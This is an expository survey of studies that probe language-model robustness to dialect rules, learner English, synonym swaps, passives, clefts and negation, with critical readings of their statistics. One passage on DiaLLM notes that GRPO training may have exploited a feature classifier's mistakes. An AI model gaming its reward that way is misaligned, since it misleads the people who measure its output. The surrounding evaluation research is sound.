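*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses Multi-VALUE to test language models and illustrates it with a short sentence.

| Sentence | Rules applied |
|---|---|
| She is always studying | None |
| She always studying | Zero copula |
| She always be studying | Zero copula and habitual "be" |

Zero copula, which drops a form of "be", is about as close as possible to a single grammatical change. The remaining words, their order and their endings stay the same, and a reader can easily supply the missing verb.

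Habitual "be" also affects a sentence's meaning. In African American English, "She be studying" means that she studies regularly, while "She studying" can mean that she is studying now. "Be" adds little here because "always" already expresses the habit, but in a sentence without "always", applying the rule would add information that the original lacked.

A complete test of two rules needs four versions, but the fourth, "She is always be studying", belongs to no dialect, because habitual "be" replaces "is". A tester can measure the effect of dropping "is" and the further effect of then adding "be", but not the effect of adding "be" alone. If a model failed only after both changes, adding "be" triggered the failure, but it may have done so only because "is" was already missing.

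### Which rules cost the most answers

Pan and colleagues applied the rules to questions from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects, from accounting to religion). They left the answer options and any supporting passages in standard English. They tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, all small models from 2024 or earlier.

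The table shows how much accuracy changed when one rule was applied wherever it fitted. The three datasets have about 32,700 usable questions in total.

| Rule | Questions it fits | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "It" in place of "there" | 1,629 | −3.11 |
| Adds "can or not?" | 3,759 | −3.01 |
| Passive with "give" | 895 | −2.68 |
| Moves a phrase to the front | 14,760 | −1.77 |
| "Y'all" in place of "you" | 1,377 | −1.26 |
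| Drops prepositions | 28,036 | −1.22 |
| Drops "be" before a noun phrase | 5,911 | −0.96 |
| Drops plural endings | 16,804 | −0.27 |

The last row is one of the few tests on recent models that change only inflections. The effect is tiny, though the test covers only plurals and doesn't use a search to choose which ones to drop.

In one clear failure, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "Which fraction is greater than 2 over 5?" with 5 over 10. When the question became "Which fraction greater than 2 over 5?", it chose 4 over 10, which equals 2 over 5. The meaning had not changed, so the missing "is" must have made the difference.

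Other examples don't isolate a single change as well. "Can you drive with a beer in Texas" became "can y'all drive with a beer in Texas", and the answer changed from no to yes. But the original "you" means anyone, whereas "y'all" normally addresses a group, so a Southerner might not use it here. In another question, the program turned "You need to" into "Y'all gotta", which changes the verb and the register as well as the pronoun.

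Pan and colleagues single out three rules: using "it" for "there", using "y'all", and leaving out "be". They say these rules can explain most of the loss in several dialects, because each rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the dialect's loss, and 64% to 85% in the American dialects. However, these shares cover only the questions that the rule fits, and "y'all" fits about 4% of questions. Going by the table, each model lost about 125 correct answers to the three rules together, roughly a quarter of the 460 or so it lost to the full African American English versions. In Singapore English, dropping prepositions causes a larger loss than any of the three, because nearly every question contains a preposition.

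### Lost answers and net losses

The abstract of the same paper reports that accuracy falls by up to 20%. This figure counts only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. For MMLU in Singapore English, the table compares it with the change in accuracy over all questions.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Change, all questions | Change, questions it had right |
|---|---|---|---|
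| Gemma-2B | 34.1% | 0.0 | −21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | −2.8 | −10.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.5% | −2.8 | −11.2 |

More than a fifth of Gemma-2B's correct answers became wrong, and as many wrong answers became right. MMLU has four options per question, so a score of 34.1% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that is mostly guessing will change many answers after any edit. The last column is an attack success rate for a test without a search. It counts only answers that went from right to wrong, not the reverse.

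This choice reverses a conclusion about how rules combine. Pan and colleagues applied two Singapore English rules separately and together. One rule drops prepositions, and the other drops "be" before a noun phrase.

| Questions counted | Sum of the two separate losses | Loss with both rules |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83 points | 1.44 points |
| Those answered correctly in standard English | 5.74 points | 4.72 points |

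Applying the rules together lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects across all the questions, but by less than that sum across the questions the models had originally answered correctly. The second result is probably because some questions are easy to disrupt, so both rules cause errors on the same ones, and each of those questions counts as only one error when the rules are combined.

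We can calculate from these figures that dropping prepositions turned about 2.3 answers in every 100 from right to wrong and about 1.8 from wrong to right. The net loss is the better measure of how much a rule matters to a group of speakers. The individual answers that became wrong are still worth inspecting, provided the tester reruns them to see whether they fail consistently.

### Trans-EnV: 38 varieties of English

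In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. They converted six sets of test questions into 18 dialects and 20 kinds of learner English, one for each combination of ten native languages and two ability levels. They took the dialect features from eWAVE. For learner English, they used a list of what learners can do at each level and errors that were unusually common among writers with a particular native language.

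A language model, rather than a set of hand-written rules, makes the changes. For each feature, it follows written instructions for checking whether the feature fits the sentence and then applying it. A second model checks after each step that the meaning is the same. The final texts have about two features each on average, so most of the results do not isolate the effect of a single rule.

The learner versions change even more. The model replaces difficult words with simpler ones before making any grammar changes, so these versions alter vocabulary and grammar together. The errors typical of each native language were identified by LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker that missed most of the wrong verb forms in Chiang and Lee's test, so verb errors may be too rare in these versions.

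The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) and WinoGrande (choosing between two words to fill a gap). The dialect and beginner columns are averages over the varieties.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, dialects | GSM8K, beginners | WinoGrande, original | WinoGrande, dialects | WinoGrande, beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 94.9% | 93.1% | 75.6% | 83.7% | 71.5% | 39.4% |
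| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 91.1% | 89.7% | 75.5% | 86.4% | 74.0% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1% | 94.1% | 76.7% | 82.3% | 71.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.1% | 93.3% | 74.9% | 73.2% | 64.4% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 94.0% | 76.7% | 91.1% | 79.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 90.5% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 60.6% | 38.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 94.2% | 76.5% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 43.6% |

The drops in score may have occurred because the rewriting changed the questions, although Lee and colleagues take them as evidence that models handle learner English badly. On the beginner version of WinoGrande, all seven models scored below the 50% that guessing would give. Unless many of them refused to choose, the rewriting must have removed or reversed the clue that decides between the two words. On the maths problems, six models that differed by more than five points on the originals scored within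 two points of each other on the beginner versions. This is what one would expect if about a fifth of the problems no longer had the same answer, whereas it would be a strange coincidence if each model had its own trouble with the grammar.

One of their printed examples shows how this can happen. In the original maths problem, Joe has twice as many cars as Robert. After two learner features are applied, the text reads "Joe has twice many car Robert", and Joe then sells "20% this one", so a reader could no longer be sure what he sold 20% of. When they checked the second model, human judges also found that about one in six of the rewrites it accepted had changed the meaning.

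The dialect results are more believable. Accuracy on the maths problems fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points, which fits the small effects in Pan and colleagues' single-rule tests. Accuracy also fell further for dialects whose grammar is more distant from American English, although the text in these dialects probably contained more changes too.

### Whether rule-made text is how anyone writes

A rule changes the grammar of a standard sentence but not its vocabulary or topic, which also vary with dialect. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) gives this example of a Northern British complaint about a late parcel: "Me parcel's not arrived; summat were up wi' the courier." A grammatical rule could supply "me" and "were", but not "summat" or "wi'". Ziems and colleagues left vocabulary out because it does not follow general rules. They also warn that eWAVE is based on interviews, so its spellings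 may not match how people write.

In their main experiment, Painter and colleagues tested whether more documented features make a text more like the dialect. They trained three small models to write in Australian, Indian and Northern British English, using answers that Multi-VALUE had converted. They then trained the models further with several methods, two of which rewarded a model for the eWAVE features that a classifier detected in its answers. One of these two, GRPO, raised the number of detected features most. Yet when people and a judge model compared answers from three of the methods, they rated GRPO's answers the least dialectal in all three varieties.

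This is weaker evidence against the rules than it seems. For two of the three models, a separate count found the fewest visible dialect markers in GRPO's answers, so the training may have exploited the classifier's mistakes. Only two people judged each variety, and they rated only one model's output. Before the reward training, the same judges had found the model trained on Multi-VALUE's text more dialectal than the ordinary one in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British, but 48% for Australian English, excluding ties.

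The judges evidently recognise some rule-made text as dialect, but it can still be an odd mixture of dialect grammar and formal vocabulary. One of the trained models wrote about decisions that "align with me core values", where the possessive "me" is real Northern grammar but "core values" is corporate language. "Y'all gotta construct a 94% confidence interval" has the same problem.

It is unclear whether such text makes models look worse than they would on real dialect. Ziems and colleagues compared rule-made questions in Indian English with versions that speakers had corrected. BERT scored 77.2 on the original questions, 70.8 on the rule-made ones and 72.3 on the corrected ones, so the rules slightly exaggerated the loss. But Pan and colleagues cite a study in which models did worse on African American English written by people than on Multi-VALUE's imitation. These findings are compatible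 because the speakers of Indian English only edited the program's questions, which left the words and topics mostly standard, while people who write from scratch choose their own words and topics.

That difference is also the best argument for using rules. If a speaker asks a question in her own words and the model fails, the cause could be the topic, an unfamiliar word, the spelling or the grammar. If the model answers the original question but fails on "Which fraction greater than 2 over 5?", the cause can only be the missing "is". As with the Wikipedia edits, text that people wrote themselves is still the better guide to how often a system will fail them.

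A tester could also apply the rules in reverse, using a program to restore the missing "is" or preposition in questions that speakers wrote themselves. The vocabulary and topic would then be real, and the two versions would still differ by only one rule. None of these studies tried this, and it would be slower because someone has to collect the questions first.

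## Changing sentence structure and word choice separately

Leaving "is" out of "She is always studying" changes little more than one detail of the grammar. Turning "The doctor returned my call" into "My call was returned by the doctor" rearranges the whole sentence, and programs that do this on a large scale tend to replace some of the words too. To find out whether a model depends more on words or on structure, a tester needs one set of perturbations that changes only the words and another that changes only the structure, and the second set has been harder to make.

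### A network that follows a target structure

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to paraphrase a sentence in whatever structure the user asks for. Training required many pairs of sentences with similar meanings but different structures, so they used over 50 million pairs produced by back-translation. In each pair, one sentence is the original English and the other is a machine translation of its Czech equivalent back into English. The new sentence usually keeps the meaning but differs in wording or order.

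A parser then analysed the grammar of the new sentences. For "She drove home", it produces a tree in which the sentence (S) splits into a noun phrase (NP, "She") and a verb phrase (VP, "drove home"), both of which split further. The network received the first sentence of a pair and the parse of the second, and learned to produce the second sentence.

Few users could write out a full parse, so they supply only a template, the top two levels of the parse tree. The template for "She drove home" is S → NP VP. Another network expands the template into a full parse, and the paraphrase network generates a sentence that fits that parse.

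The output had the requested template 64.5% of the time when the network received the correct full parse, and 51.6% of the time when it received a parse expanded from a template. Plain back-translation matched the requested template 11.1% of the time and kept the original sentence's template 28.7% of the time. The test is strict, because one extra phrase near the top of the tree counts as a failure. Crowd workers rated 62.3% of the template-based outputs as grammatical paraphrases, 18.3% as not paraphrases, and the rest as ungrammatical paraphrases.

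Iyyer and colleagues then attacked two small networks with pre-BERT architectures. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other judged entailment on the SICK dataset. The team used ten templates to paraphrase each example, removed paraphrases that differed too much from the original, and counted the example as broken if any remaining paraphrase turned a right answer into a wrong one. Workers then labelled a sample of the successful attacks.

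| | Broken | Workers gave the original label | Broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, chosen structures | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| Film reviews, plain back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| SICK, chosen structures | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| SICK, plain back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

Multiplying the first two columns suggests the network found valid attacks on about 32% of the reviews, and back-translation on about 14%. For the last column, Iyyer and colleagues added paraphrases of the training examples to the training data. This made the models more robust to chosen structures, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. But the added paraphrases used the same templates as the attack, so the gain may not extend to other structures, as they acknowledge.

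The template controls the structure of the network's output but not its wording. Given the sentence "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" and a template that puts a clause first, the network wrote "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". The clause moved, but "burglar" also became "thief", "excellent" became "great", and "you seem to be" became the prediction "you'll be". The network learned to change both structure and wording because the back-translated pairs used to train it differ in both.

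Some of its paraphrases come much closer to a purely structural change. The review classifier misclassified "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" when it was reworded as "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", which changes only the word order and an article. Another successful attack removed both adjectives from a review that called a film "moody, heartbreaking", and the new version began "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style". The success rates count both kinds of example, so they do not measure how much damage structural changes do alone.

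### Two sets of rewrites for 23 models

Instruction-following language models can be told to change a sentence's structure but keep its words. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to make two versions of each of three sets of test questions, one with new words and one with new sentence structures.

For the new words, they asked Llama to replace words with suitable synonyms, preserve the meaning and technical terms, and list every replacement. For the new structures, a parser first broke each text into sentences and found the subject, object and other main parts. A program then checked which of eight transformations the sentence allowed, picked one at random, and had Llama carry it out. The eight are four kinds of change, each with its reverse or a variant:

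- Active to passive. The sentence must have a subject and a direct object, and the main verb must not be "have", which rules out results like "A car is had by her".
- Extraposition, which moves a clause from subject position to the end, as when "That she resigned surprised everyone" becomes "It surprised everyone that she resigned".
- Wh-movement, which brings a question word to the front, as when "The treaty ended which war?" becomes "Which war did the treaty end?"
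- Dative alternation, as between "gave the patient the drug" and "gave the drug to the patient".

Llama changed only the main clause of each sentence and left any embedded clauses alone.

The 23 target models ranged in size from Google's Gemma 3 270M to Qwen3-235B, and included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They answered MMLU's multiple-choice questions, 1,000 SQuAD questions about Wikipedia passages, and AMEGA's 135 open-ended questions about clinical cases. An automatic judge scores each AMEGA case out of 50 for how well the answers follow medical guidelines. The table shows the average drop in score and the correlation between the models' rankings before and after the change.

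| | Loss, new words | Loss, new structure | Ranking correlation, new words | Ranking correlation, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Kostić and colleagues used McNemar's test on each model, which compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. On MMLU, the loss from new words was highly significant for 22 of the 23 models. The exception was Gemma 3 270M, which scored only 13.3% on the original questions. On AMEGA, the loss from new words was significant for nine models and the loss from new structures for five.

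The ranking correlation is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so new words reversed two or three pairs on MMLU, while new structures reversed about 16 on SQuAD. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD with new words, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th with new structures. Kostić and colleagues conclude that rankings on complex tasks are unreliable. However, many of the models already had nearly equal scores, especially on AMEGA, so a small change in either model's score could reverse a pair.

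### "Ladder of necessities"

Kostić and colleagues also conclude that language models depend more on surface patterns of words than on grammatical structure. Their main evidence is the gap on MMLU, but their own example from that test shows a problem with this evidence.

| | Original | New words | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Abraham Maslow proposed the idea" | "Abraham Maslow proposed the concept" | The idea comes first and "was proposed by Abraham Maslow" |
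| Question | "Which of the following approaches expresses this?" | "Which of the following methods expresses this?" | "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?" |
| Right answer | Hierarchy of needs | Ladder of necessities | Hierarchy of needs |
| A wrong answer | Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit | Expectancy-value |

"Ladder of necessities" describes roughly the same idea as "hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, but it isn't an established name for it. The instruction to preserve technical terms evidently failed here, and also in the wrong answers, since "expectancy-value" is the name of another theory of motivation. A student who knew Maslow's work could still guess the answer, but the question now tests whether someone can recognise a theory under an invented name. In law or medicine, where near-synonyms can have different technical meanings, a similar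 swap could leave a question with no right answer. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the altered questions.

Even Llama, which had chosen the replacement words as equivalent to the originals, lost 9.3 points on the questions that used them, more than the average model did.

The pattern of losses on MMLU also fits the idea that the new words spoiled some of the questions. If a change makes a share $q$ of the questions unanswerable, and models then guess among the four options, a model with accuracy $a$ loses

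$$q\,(a-0.25).$$

The eight models that scored at least 80% on the originals lost 15–17% of their accuracy above guessing, and the nine that scored between 57% and 72% lost 17–24%. A single value of $q$ near one fifth therefore accounts for most of the results, and it would also explain why the rankings hardly changed.

This also affects the paper's conclusion that larger models are less robust to new words on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues based on a correlation of 0.84 between a model's size and the accuracy it lost. But larger models had more right answers to lose, and the strongest models lost a slightly smaller share of theirs than mid-ranking models did. Real sensitivity to wording could produce similar total losses if each model failed on different questions. The altered questions are public, so someone could check whether the models all fail on the same ones.

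On SQuAD, the new words were less likely to spoil the question, because Kostić and colleagues told Llama to leave the answer unchanged wherever it appeared in the passage. The gap between the effects of new words and new structures was much smaller than on MMLU. When only an exact match counted as right, new words lowered the 23 models' average score by 4.2 points and new structures lowered it by 2.7. On a score that gives credit for answers with a similar meaning, the losses were 1.8 and 1.7 points. Protecting the answers may not fully explain the smaller gap, because SQuAD also differs from MMLU in other ways, such as having its answers in the passage.

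### What a small loss from new structures means

The small loss from new structures is consistent with both a model that understands sentence structure and one that ignores it, so the experiment cannot distinguish them. A reader with a perfect grasp of grammar would answer the active and passive versions of a question equally well, so a model that understands structure should lose little. A model that ignores structure should also lose little, because the words usually make the meaning clear by themselves. For example, word order hardly matters in a question about Maslow proposing an idea, because an idea can't propose Maslow.

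A better test would remove the clues that words provide. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) did this by using a made-up verb, "blorked", in sentences chosen to make its meaning hard to guess. People were about equally accurate on active and passive test sentences, while the language models were less accurate on the passive ones. This supports the view that models have trouble with structure when the words give no clues, and suggests that MMLU questions would hide much of that trouble because they are full of familiar words.

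New words do not always lower a model's score either. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports better results when a prompt replaces a vague instruction with more specific vocabulary, for example by naming the labels "positive, negative, or neutral" instead of asking how people feel about a text. *Brittlebench* found that paraphrases by a language model do relatively little harm and sometimes improve the scores of openly available models. This may be because language models rewrite text in a standard style that is easier for other models to process. If so, the measured harm from each set of rewrites may be too low, because Llama wrote both.

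### Matching the amount of change

A fair comparison also needs the two versions to differ from the original by the same amount. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 patient descriptions, changing 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 60% of the tokens. Llama-3.1-8B then decided whether each patient could manage at home and whether they should visit a clinic. As the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the share of changed decisions rose from 6% to 14% on the first question and from 5% to 13% on the second. Decisions on a third question showed no trend because the model gave nearly every patient the same answer.

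Twelve times as much change therefore altered a little over twice as many decisions. If the same held for MMLU, the amount of change could explain part of the gap between 7.72 and 1.64 points, but probably not all of it. Dividing each loss by the number of changed words would not correct for this, because the loss does not grow in proportion to that number.

It is also unclear how to count changes. In the Maslow example, Llama replaced ten words for the first version, five in the question and five in the answer options. The restructured version contains only four new words ("was", "by", "is" and "expressed"), so by this measure the first version changed far more. But if moving a word counts as deleting it from one place and inserting it in another, the restructured question differs from the original by 14 edits, more than the first version's ten. A tester could therefore reverse the apparent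 mismatch by choosing a different measure.

*Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (2022) measures changes in words and structure separately. Its program replaces words in a sentence, compares the parses before and after, and keeps the version that changes the most words with the least change to the parse. According to the paper, no method of replacing words can guarantee that the structure stays the same. The replacements may also change the meaning, but the two measurements show how much the words and the structure each changed. A program that rearranges sentences could do the reverse, keeping the version that changes the parse most and the words least.

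A matched comparison of words and structure would need several things that Kostić and colleagues' experiment lacks:

- Both versions should alter the same parts of each question. Answer options are mostly short phrases without a clause to rearrange, so the simplest choice is to leave them alone in both versions and protect names and technical terms.
- Both should cover the same questions. Some sentences allow none of the eight transformations, and every unaltered question lowers the average loss.
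- Each kind of change should come in several amounts, so that the tester can compare two curves instead of two points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for typing errors and added filler. Errors did more harm as their severity rose, while filler did almost none at any setting.
- A fourth version should change both words and structure, to show whether the two effects add up.
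- People should answer the altered questions too. If they also do worse with new words, the loss is not just a fault in the models.

The amount of change is harder to vary for sentence structure than for word choice, because a clause is either active or passive. A short question with one main clause may allow only one change. A tester would have to use longer texts and vary how many clauses change, which would exclude many MMLU questions.

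Yang and colleagues add a further control for experiments that change a single property. They compare the effect of the change with that of an ordinary paraphrase that alters the same share of tokens, to within half a percentage point where possible. In one test, swapping a patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to medical exam questions and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not evidence of bias. The paraphrases may also alter the meaning slightly, which would make the control too strict, so a change that does no more harm than a paraphrase could still have a small effect of its own. The same control could be applied to sentence structure, to show whether a passive does more harm than any other rewording of the same size.

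Some studies that test sentence structure also change the words. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) compares "lexical" and "syntactic" changes to clinical prompts, but its syntactic changes may also replace phrases with similar ones, so if they reduce performance more, the new phrases could be the reason.

### Passives and clefts in political statements

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) started with 239 policy statements from websites that help voters compare parties, such as one that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. They used a language model to rewrite each statement in up to four ways and checked every rewrite by hand. They then had four small models rate their agreement with each version 30 times, on a scale from 1 to 7.

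The table shows how much a model's average rating typically differed between a statement and its rewrite, in points on that scale. A cleft splits a sentence in two to emphasize one part.

| Rewrite | Example | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Request" becomes "make a request" | "able to make a request for" | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Passive | "able to be requested by organizers" | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
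| Cleft with "what" | "What the organizers … request is" | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Cleft with "it" | "It is the vaccination certificate that" | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

In all four models, the rewrites had the same order of effect. The first rewrite, which adds a few words and leaves most of the sentence in place, had the smallest effect, and the two clefts, which rearrange the sentence most, had the largest. This is roughly the opposite of what Kostić and colleagues found, although the first rewrite changes the wording much less than a list of synonyms does.

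The clefts may have had more effect because they change the meaning slightly. "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers … should be able to request" implies that organisers should not be able to request something else, such as a passport. A reader who wanted organisers to be able to request both might agree with the original statement but reject the cleft. The passives keep the meaning better but can be clumsy. In the printed example, a certificate "should be able to be requested", which few people would write.

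Political statements have no right answer, so these shifts are not errors in the way that wrong MMLU answers are. They do show that hand-checked changes to sentence structure can affect a model's output more than it varies between repeated answers. *FLUKE*, covered in the next section, also includes active-to-passive changes and edits to other linguistic properties.

### "Should" and "should not"

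In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 23 models on ethical decisions using four sentence patterns they call syntactic frames. They wrote 14 dilemmas, two for each of seven fields such as medicine, business and war. In one, a repairman cannot afford an operation that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily break into a business where he has worked. They gave each model a dilemma and one proposed decision, and asked it to agree or disagree. They ran each version 30 times per model, which gave 39,975 usable answers.

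Two of the frames contain "not", so agreement does not always mean support for the action. Elkins and Chun correct for this by converting every answer into a vote for or against the action. Agreeing with "should" counts as a vote for it, and so does disagreeing with "should not". If a model's answers consistently oppose the robbery, they count as votes against it in all four frames. The table shows the average share of votes for the action across all the dilemmas.

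| Proposed decision in the robbery dilemma | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery" | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery" | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store" | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store" | 49% | 61% | 97% |

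For each model and dilemma, Elkins and Chun subtract the lowest of the four shares from the highest. This gives an instability index from 0 to 1, where 0 means the model's votes don't depend on the frame. The average was 0.52. The small open models averaged 0.81, and each of the two commercial groups averaged 0.36, with Gemini 3 Flash at 0.00, GPT-5.1 at 0.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71. Letting a model reason before answering lowered the index for Grok 4.1 from 0.48 to 0.23 but helped other models less.

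Part of the index is random variation. With 30 answers per frame, a model with a 50% chance of voting for the action in every frame would score about 0.19 on average, because the highest and lowest of four samples differ by chance. That is just under 0.2, the point at which Elkins and Chun stop calling a model robust. In their significance tests, which account for chance, the frame had a significant effect in 61.9% of model-dilemma combinations.

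A more serious problem is that the correction wrongly assumes the frames are logically equivalent once the polarity, positive or negative, is reversed. If $O(A)$ means "they ought to do $A$", the first two frames state $O(A)$ and $O(\neg A)$. These cannot both be true, but both are false when the action is permissible but not required. Someone who thinks the father may rob the store but has no duty to do so should disagree with both proposals. The correction records that as one vote against the robbery and one vote for it. This position is reasonable for many of the dilemmas, since Elkins and Chun deliberately chose ones without an obvious answer.

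The fourth frame changes even more. A person who disapproves of robbery can still reject "They should not save their daughter", because abandoning a child is terrible or because there might be another way to pay. The 97% is therefore poor evidence that small models endorse the crime. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that the frames may differ pragmatically, for instance because "should not" implies that someone was considering the action.

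Elkins and Chun suggest that the small models respond to "rob the store" and ignore the "not". A simpler possibility is that these models disagree with most proposals, however they are worded. Converted back into answers, the votes show that the small open models disagreed with 71%, 80%, 54% and 97% of the proposals in the four frames. A model that always disagreed would vote against the action in the two positive frames and for it in the two negative ones, so its index would be exactly 1. OLMo 3 7B, an openly available model, averaged 1.00, which means it scored the maximum in every dilemma.

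A tester could separate these explanations by adding clearly good proposals, such as calling an ambulance for someone who is unconscious. A model that ignores "not" would agree both that a bystander should call one and that a bystander should not, while a model that tends to disagree would reject both statements. Wording can also bias models towards one answer. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026) found that many models are more likely to answer "Yes" when the question contains an expression that invites agreement.

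Every open model in the audit was small, so the comparison can't show whether the gap between open and commercial models comes from size or from alignment, meaning training that makes a model follow people's intentions. Elkins and Chun attribute the gap to the companies' investment in alignment, not to size.

Even if the logic were exact, adding "not" would not be a purely structural change, because it reverses the meaning and leaves the word order almost the same. Huang and colleagues class negation as a change of meaning, separate from passives and clefts. They also tested reversing statements by replacing "able" with "unable" instead of adding "not". In three of their four models, the two methods shifted the average rating by almost the same amount. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, the shift was 1.58 points with "not" and 1.64 with the opposite word. Both methods also produced more inconsistent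 positions than passives and clefts did. Models' difficulty with "should not" may therefore come largely from the reversed meaning, however it is expressed.

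## FLUKE: one small edit per linguistic property, checked by people

Most of the experiments so far test one or two linguistic properties and use their own models and datasets, so their results are hard to compare. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) makes up to 17 kinds of small edit to each of six datasets and runs the same large language models on all of them.

### Templates and control codes

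*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which borrows from software testing. A tester might write a template with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and a program fills the gaps from lists to make sentences like "I didn't love the food". CheckList also edits existing texts in ways that should either not change a model's answer or shift it in a known direction.

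The team tested three commercial sentiment services, BERT and RoBERTa. Swapping two neighbouring letters in tweets to airlines changed 4–10% of the models' predictions. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", RoBERTa was wrong 7% of the time and the other four at least 85% of the time. RoBERTa did much worse at deciding whether two questions were duplicates. It was wrong on 98.6% of pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", which mean the same thing, and on every pair like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", which mean different things. Testing both kinds of pair is sensible because a model that called everything a duplicate would get all the Anna and Benjamin pairs right.

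Templates isolate a property well because the tester controls every word, but the sentences are all alike and some are stilted. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) adapted CheckList's edits to large language models.

To write more varied edits, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-2 on pairs of related sentences. The resulting system, *Polyjuice*, rewrites a sentence according to a code for the kind of change. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight codes, including negation, deletion and restructuring. The user can also blank out the words to change (*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, 2022). But the code doesn't prevent other changes. *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (2024) found that Polyjuice's negations often brought in unrelated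 concepts, such as a dining room or Germany.

*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2022) edits text using codes that describe who did what to whom. In one example, from a copy of the program's documentation on the website AlphaNeural, the code specifies the verb "comfort" in the active past tense, with "the doctor" comforting an athlete. Changing "active" to "passive" in the code should produce a sentence that describes the same event with a different structure. Using *Tailor* to perturb about 2% of a model's training data also raised the model's score by 5.8 points on an entailment test designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues in sentence structure.

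### How FLUKE makes and checks an edit

By 2025, a general-purpose model could follow a written request for an edit, so FLUKE needs no specially trained generator. For four classification tasks, it works as follows:

1. The program picks a random text from a dataset and gives it to GPT-4o with a prompt that describes one edit and gives examples.
2. It measures how many characters GPT-4o changed and discards versions that changed "more than expected".
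3. Four paid raters compare the original with the new version. They judge whether the intended edit is there and whether the text is fluent and makes sense. A majority has to accept it.
4. Raters then do the task themselves on the edited text, without seeing the original answer. Their majority answer becomes the correct one, and the researchers drop the text if the raters find it unclear.

The table shows the 17 tests, with the share of edits that passed the first round of human checks. The paper gives no rates for spelling, capitals or punctuation.

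| Test | Example | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "beautiful" → "beautifull" | – |
| Capitals | "The professor" → "The pRoFeSsOr" | – |
| Punctuation | "little movie" → "littlemovie" | – |
| Derived word | "killed" → "assassinated" | 50% |
| Compound word | "new" → "brand-new" | 61% |
| Active to passive | "Billy beat Tommy" → "Tommy was beaten by Billy" | 76% |
| Swapped roles | "Bob sued Bill" → "Bill sued Bob" | 59% |
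| Conjunction | "hunting" → "hunting and poaching" | 84% |
| Concept | "organization" → "association" | 75% |
| Negation | "were afraid" → "were not afraid" | 73% |
| Linking word | "when he stopped" → "after he stopped" | 63% |
| Appraisal | "turns her down" → "coldly turns her down" | 86% |
| Casual style | "a child suffer" → "a kid suffer" | 93% |
| Singapore English | "would not say no" → "dun wan say no" | 86% |
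| Old-fashioned word | "badly" → "ill" | 80% |
| Names and places | "Anna" → "Dongxin" | 82% |
| Length | "and it was swimming" → "swimming" | 72% |

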